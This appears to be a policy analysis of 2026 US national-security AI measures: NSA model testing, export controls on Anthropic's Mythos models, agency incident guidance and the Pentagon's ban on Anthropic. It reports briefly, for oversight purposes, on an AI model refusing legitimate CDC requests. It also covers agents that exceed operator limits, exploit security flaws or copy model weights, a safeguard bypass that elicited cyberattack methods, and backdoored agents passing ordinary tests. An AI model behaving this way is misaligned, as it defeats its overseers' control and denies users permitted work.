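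The FBI's role is less clear than some reporting suggests. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) says the president directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies. The memorandum applies that phrase to the whole "national security enterprise" and names the FBI's director only in the list of recipients. The FBI is covered as part of the intelligence community, but section 4(c) doesn't name it among the agencies that must form partnerships. The other agencies would be unwise to leave it out, because it has most of the government's experience with cases like Linwei Ding's.

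Intelligence agencies must also prioritize collecting information about foreign AI that threatens the United States. This could help protect American AI developers. If analysts learned that a foreign laboratory was using an unpublished American training method, they could warn the developer that it probably had a leak.

Section 4(b) concerns the government's own computing. The president's science adviser and budget director had 90 days to draw up a plan for advanced AI data centres with "high security requirements" and for an AI test range, presumably a closed network where agencies can try out attacks and defences. If Congress pays for them, these sites could offer the kind of protection RAND describes at its upper security levels. They would protect only the copies that the government runs, while the developer's original weights would stay on commercial servers, where a thief could still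 try to steal them.

### The restriction on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of its Mythos 5 model, to the public on 9 June. Amazon researchers got a Mythos-class model to describe cyberattack methods it was supposed to withhold. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, took the matter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune, as cited by International Business Times. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on both models, as Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports.

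Anthropic had to stop foreign nationals from using the models, both abroad and in the United States, including its own foreign employees. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States as an export to that person's country. An AI company knows its customers' email addresses and payment cards, but usually not their citizenship. If a hospital had a subscription, Anthropic couldn't tell whether the person using it was American or Canadian. The company said it could comply only by suspending access for all customers.

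Fable 5 had been public for three days, so Moonshot had little time to collect the answers the September advisory accuses it of using, unless it regained access later.

Anthropic said the security concern didn't justify the government's measures. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists and executives, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the administration to lift the restriction. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", and that taking them away would hurt American defenders more than it would hurt their enemies.

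The restriction was also poorly suited to the problem. Amazon had reported a way around the model's safeguards that American and foreign criminals alike could use. Cynthia Kaiser, formerly of the FBI's cyber division, pointed out that hackers already buy American identities to reach restricted models, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. Officials could reply that foreign intelligence services are the most dangerous users, and that export controls let them act within days, while a new rule would have taken months.

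Allied governments, banks and companies lost access to Mythos 5 without warning. Britain's AI Security Institute was among them, although allies kept the earlier Mythos Preview. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said every nation would now ask what it needed to "achieve sovereignty". The measure was meant to protect national security, but parts of the NSA, the agency that is supposed to judge such tools, also lost access (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

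Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the ban was unlikely to last. She argued that AI companies employ so many foreign researchers that keeping them away from a model was almost the same as stopping the company's research. Anthropic and the White House soon began talks, and by 18 June they were drafting a common way to rate such incidents, based on how far someone had got past the safeguards, which abilities they had reached and whether there were real effects. On 21 June Trump said he no longer saw Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a national security threat. On 22 June, ten days after the shutdown, ordinary customers still had no access to the models, and intelligence agencies were negotiating to get Mythos back.

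### What the agencies have delivered

The two documents gave the agencies a series of deadlines, all of which passed by early October.

| Task | Main agencies | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, NSA, CISA | 2 July |
| Classified benchmark and voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA | 1 August |
| Plan for high-security computing sites | White House science and budget offices | 3 September |
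| Partnerships with AI companies | Defense, Energy, national intelligence, NSA | 3 October |
| Basic security practices for the agencies' own AI | Defense, national intelligence, NSA | 3 October |
| Standard methods for testing national security AI | NSA, national intelligence | 3 October |

On 3 August the White House said the framework was complete. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but the public has seen only descriptions of it. The benchmark and threshold are classified. The framework isn't, but officials still declined to release it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

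A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute depends on American companies for access to their models.

The government had begun to influence releases before the framework was ready. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because the company had planned to open the model to everyone. Officials cleared a broad launch by 8 July. This episode is the best public evidence of how early review works. It differs from the order in at least one way, because officials asked OpenAI to delay its public launch, whereas the order provides only for government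 access before a model goes to trusted partners.

In October, CAISI, the AI Security Center and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they cover "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and gets around its operator's limits. The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their security. They also ask developers to watch for agents that copy model weights or run a model without supervision, because an agent could cause a theft without a spy being involved. The agencies treat tricking an agent with hidden instructions as an ordinary attack, because someone told the agent what to do.

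The October document shows the NSA and CAISI working together, but Executive Order 14409 doesn't name CAISI or give it a clear role. Officials consult CAISI's parent body, NIST, on the design of the framework, but the order doesn't list NIST among those the NSA's director consults before labelling a model. CAISI still has its own voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have let it test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, and other developers have since joined them. A developer might therefore send the same model to CAISI for unclassified tests and to the NSA for classified ones.

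CAISI has struggled to carry out its role. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its test results. OpenAI has called for the centre to have more money and support. It may be acting out of public spirit, or it may prefer a civilian tester to an intelligence agency.

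### How voluntary is a secret label?

Supporters of the framework can point out that a developer may ignore it without breaking any law. According to Just Security, the administration could have created compulsory licensing only under an existing statute, which the order doesn't cite, or a new one. Without either, the courts would quickly have blocked the attempt.

Critics worry less about the order alone than about its combination with export controls. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, suggested on 16 June that the ban on foreign users might preview how the administration would regulate AI. Ten days later the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as the start of a "de facto involuntary" approval system. From the political left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing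 System* reaches the same conclusion. It argues that the government frightens other companies into taking part by punishing those that don't comply.

The Anthropic case doesn't quite fit that argument. Anthropic had given the NSA early access to Mythos, and the reported reason for the restriction was Amazon's discovery, not a refusal to cooperate. The case suggests instead that cooperation doesn't protect developers from restrictions. Either way, OpenAI had good reason to agree when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

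Secrecy adds to the pressure. Officials share a model's results with its developer only "as appropriate", and employees without security clearances may never see them. If a developer believes its model crossed the threshold only because the testers gave it too much help, it can't inspect the tasks to check, and the order provides no appeal. The label itself has no legal effect, but a company that released a model after the NSA had called it dangerous would risk export controls, and lawsuits if someone misused it. The framework is legally voluntary, but a large developer would find it hard to refuse.

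Part of this is easy to fix without publishing the benchmark. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for a public screen, based on a model's abilities or the computing power behind it, that any developer could use to check whether its model was likely to face review. The government could also let a security-cleared expert from outside the NSA re-examine a disputed result.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make reviews compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release and generally follow its recommendations. The review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

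The compulsory system would give developers some protection that the voluntary one lacks. The Commerce Department would have to write regulations, the NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, and a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new session in January, its sponsors will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both houses and seem eager to investigate AI policy.

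### Test copies as a target for thieves

The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats could attract attackers. The danger depends on what the government holds. If officials test a model by sending requests to the developer's servers, they never receive the weights, so a thief who broke into the government's network would find only the test results.

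But a classified benchmark makes remote testing awkward. To run it on a company's ordinary servers, the NSA would have to send secret tasks to people who may have no clearance, and the company's logs might keep a record of those tasks. The agency will probably want the model on a secure network instead, either its own or one that a cleared cloud company runs. That requires another copy of the weights, which RAND discourages at SL3 and above.

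The number of copies the NSA holds depends heavily on whether it deletes them. If five developers each submitted four models a year and the NSA erased every copy after 30 days, it would hold fewer than two at a time on average. If it kept them all, it would have 20 after a year, and one successful break-in could expose the best work of five competitors. The order limits access to 30 days but has no explicit rule about erasing copies.

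Defenders of government testing can argue that the NSA guards secrets better than most companies do, because it has cleared staff, isolated networks and decades of experience with foreign spies. They can add that a state that wants the weights might find the developer's office an easier target. But American intelligence agencies have had serious breaches too, and if Warner's account is even roughly right, testers using Mythos found weaknesses in the kind of network that would hold the copies. The government should repair those weaknesses before it stores any developer's weights there.

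As a compromise, officials could bring their tasks to a sealed machine at the developer's site, run the model there, and leave with the scores. This would let the developer keep its weights and the NSA keep its questions without either having to trust the other's network. Confidential computing, which RAND recommends at SL4, is meant for this kind of arrangement.

The clearinghouse may be a more attractive target than the test copies. Its records could include unrepaired flaws, which a hacker could use the same day without chips or AI expertise. It should therefore keep the details of each flaw only as long as it needs them, and show them only to the people repairing it.

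### The NSA or a civilian tester

The argument for the NSA is that its hacking experience and secret intelligence help its staff tell an impressive demonstration from a real threat. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. CAISI is part of the government, but it would struggle to do the whole job as well with its current budget and no permanent director.

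Hickok objects to an intelligence agency deciding in secret which models are dangerous and helping to choose who gets them first. She notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. She also says outsiders can't get the results through freedom of information requests. They can file requests, but the NSA can withhold classified material, which has much the same effect.

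The NSA also has a conflict of interest. A model that finds zero-days is as useful for spying as for defence, and NSPM-11 directs the security agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly. During its 30 days, the NSA could use a model to look for flaws in foreign systems before the software's makers could find them. The order requires limits on how the government uses a model, but these are presumably in the unpublished framework, so outsiders can't tell whether they rule this out. A civilian body with no spying mission would be much less tempted to use a model this way.

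A civilian tester could also examine risks other than hacking. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. A civilian tester could publish its findings too, which would help a hospital, for example, choose a model. But CAISI loses much of this advantage over the NSA as long as it keeps its results to itself and reports informally to the president's staff.

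Dividing the work between the NSA and CAISI would probably be better than giving all of it to either. The NSA could write and run the secret hacking tests, since nobody else in government is as well placed. A properly funded CAISI could run the other tests, decide whether a model deserves the label after seeing the NSA's evidence, and publish a short explanation without the secret details. They would sometimes disagree, which would slow a few releases. But a developer could make its case to an agency other than the NSA, and Congress would have a public decision to examine.

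## The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

Three months before the June orders, the Pentagon used laws against sabotage to bar Anthropic from military work, though it didn't accuse the company of having sabotaged anything. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control.

### How a contract dispute became a ban

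American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, with few complaints, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but had always prohibited the two disputed uses.

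In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI could do so much with data about Americans. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

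On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

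Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Three days later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, completed a four-page memo on the risk, and Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract.

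### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed the older one, section 3252, because it feared that foreign powers would slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. If a manufacturer hides code in its routers so that a foreign service can read the army's messages, for example, the defence secretary can exclude that manufacturer from sensitive systems without the hearing that contractors normally get. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the culprits as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

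The newer law, section 4713, has a broader definition. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with opposite results.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same acts, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
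| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Ruling in 2026 | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California decision. They thought "subvert", unlike "manipulate", implied bad intent. But the two courts disagree about free speech. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the D.C. majority attributed the government's action to the contract dispute, and noted that the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's public advocacy.

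The timing supports Lin, since Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" the day after Amodei's public statement. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because Hegseth's deadline for the company to accept the contract expired that same day.

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. The D.C. ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using it. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has overturned rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

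### Testing the government's argument

The government argues that a developer could hide something in a language model because nobody can fully inspect one. It says Anthropic could use this, or its control of the model, to stop the military from doing things the company dislikes, and that the company's behaviour suggested it might. It concludes that only complete exclusion would remove the danger.

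**Opacity.** The government is right that models are hard to inspect. Lin gave weight to the tests that the Pentagon and cloud companies run on each new Claude model, and the government offered no evidence that these were inadequate. But the tests may be less reassuring than she thought, because the poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues built scored almost as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. A determined developer might therefore get a backdoor past the Pentagon's testers. That is true of every developer, though, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other models.

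In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied with detailed evidence, which the government did not dispute. The company delivers a finished model, which then runs on systems it cannot reach. It can't see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, it would have to train a replacement, and the Pentagon would decide whether to install it. In court, the government argued instead that a future version might contain a hidden change.

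Anthropic's answer depends on where the model runs. If the developer controls the servers, a customer can lose access to the model at any time, as parts of the NSA did with Mythos 5 in June.

Michael's memo claimed that the restrictions in Anthropic's terms of use gave the company an "operational veto" and so met the definition of a supply-chain risk. Lin rejected this because section 3252 covers covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The terms were also only contractual promises, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

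The D.C. majority relied on a different kind of restriction, Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks. The judges held that this training could "manipulate" the product, whatever the company's reasons. In 2025, for example, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A similar refusal during a battle could lead to deaths. However, a buyer can often find such refusals by testing the model on the job beforehand, whereas similar testing of a router would not reveal secret code in it.

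Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", like the words around it, should cover only deceptive or subversive acts. She wrote that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The National Law Review points out that the majority's reading could cover any software company that can send out updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Henderson's reading seems better, because a definition that fits most modern software doesn't help identify dangerous suppliers.

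Michael gave several reasons for distrusting Anthropic. The company had insisted on terms stricter than the law and had criticised the Pentagon in the press during the talks. In a conversation with a contractor, an executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The court record doesn't show what the executive objected to. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use.

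Michael also said Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to the restrictions. A commander with two minutes to decide can't wait for a company's permission, so this was a good reason to choose another supplier. But it is poor evidence that Anthropic planned to tamper with Claude secretly, because a company with that plan wouldn't need to ask for a call.

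The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government in the D.C. case, states the principle more broadly. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, its senior fellow Joel Thayer says a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This is a strong argument for letting elected governments decide how to fight, and for ending the contract, but it doesn't show that the company is a potential saboteur.

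**Complete exclusion.** The Pentagon could have ended its contract and bought another model, with Amodei's help. Both laws require the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Lin found only bare statements that none was, and no sign that anyone had considered an alternative. The government replied that ending its own contract would have left Claude inside other contractors' products. The D.C. majority accepted this kind of reasoning and allowed Hegseth to prefer a "clean break" to a slow review of each system.

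The concern about other contractors is reasonable, but it can't justify all of Hegseth's announcement. A company that made engines for the air force would have had to stop using Claude even to answer questions from its civilian customers. The government admitted in court that no law allowed that part of the order.

### The NSA and Mythos

In April, news reports included in the California court record said the NSA had begun to deploy Mythos. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and the D.C. Circuit had just refused to suspend the section 4713 ban. The ban gave Pentagon units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which could explain why an agency was still using an old model but not why it would start using a new one. The reports fit the later account of the NSA's tests on classified systems.

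An agency that truly suspected a developer of sabotage would be unlikely to use its model to search secret networks for weak points. The government might say that testing software is less risky than combat because a refusal by Mythos would only briefly delay the testers, but this wouldn't address the risk of sabotage. Lin noted that the government had submitted no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

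The episode suggests the agencies depend on developers for particular abilities more than Hegseth implied when he told Anthropic he had many other vendors. He may have been right about general-purpose chatbots, but when one company has the best tool for an urgent job, an agency that refuses to deal with it has to accept a worse tool or wait. Anthropic's advantage may not last long, since OpenAI soon announced its own cyber model. In an October brief, 17 former national security officials cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as a sign of how the ban could harm the country, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

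### How the June memorandum handles the problem

NSPM-11 addresses the fear that a developer could switch off a model, but it does not call anyone an adversary. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to write contracts ensuring that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system they rely on, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that a vendor could still make such changes with the government's prior approval.

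This approach is better than the supply-chain label because it applies to every supplier and depends on what a company can do, which engineers can check, rather than on whether officials trust it. A developer could comply by delivering a fixed model to run on government-controlled machines, much as Anthropic says it already did. Complying would be harder if the model ran on the developer's own servers, because its engineers need to be able to make repairs there. Approval also takes time, so if a developer found a dangerous fault in a model, the military might have to keep using the faulty version until an official approved the repair.

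A clause that bars a company from switching off a model it has supplied doesn't oblige it to supply later models. The clause also doesn't clearly cover a model that already refuses certain tasks on delivery, because nobody has modified it since. The agencies would have to find those refusals in testing, or agree in the contract on what the model may refuse.

The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Crowell & Moring read this as a threat to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Losing a contract does less damage than being publicly labeled a security risk. But "pattern of conduct" is vague, so a company can't be sure how much it can disagree with the government before it risks losing its contracts.

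### What companies may now keep to themselves

Security agencies need developers to be frank about their weaknesses, but the dispute gives developers reasons to be less open. In his memo, Michael cited Anthropic's negotiating position and an executive's remark to a contractor as evidence of risk. The D.C. majority cited the company's account of how it trains Claude. Another developer's lawyers might conclude that engineers should say less about, for example, how often a model mistakes a school bus for an army truck, which a commander needs to know before using the model to choose targets.

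The former officials also warned that developers might avoid building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could get them banned. Their brief supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing, and nobody has yet shown that developers are doing this. But they do have an incentive to, especially smaller companies. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, although the D.C. Circuit noted that its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban. A start-up with mostly military customers might go bankrupt before a court could rule.

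A company also takes a risk if it hides a restriction until the military depends on its model, because it will look much less trustworthy than Anthropic did and could put soldiers in danger. It would do better to settle its limits in writing before signing a contract.

Companies can treat information about attacks differently, because details such as a stolen password or a suspicious internet address reveal little about a developer's views on war, and sharing them quickly may protect others. A developer could leave this sharing to security staff who take no part in contract talks, and ask the NSA to agree in writing not to pass their reports to procurement officials. That promise would be more reliable if Congress put it into law, because the NSA's director answers to the same defence secretary who imposed the ban.
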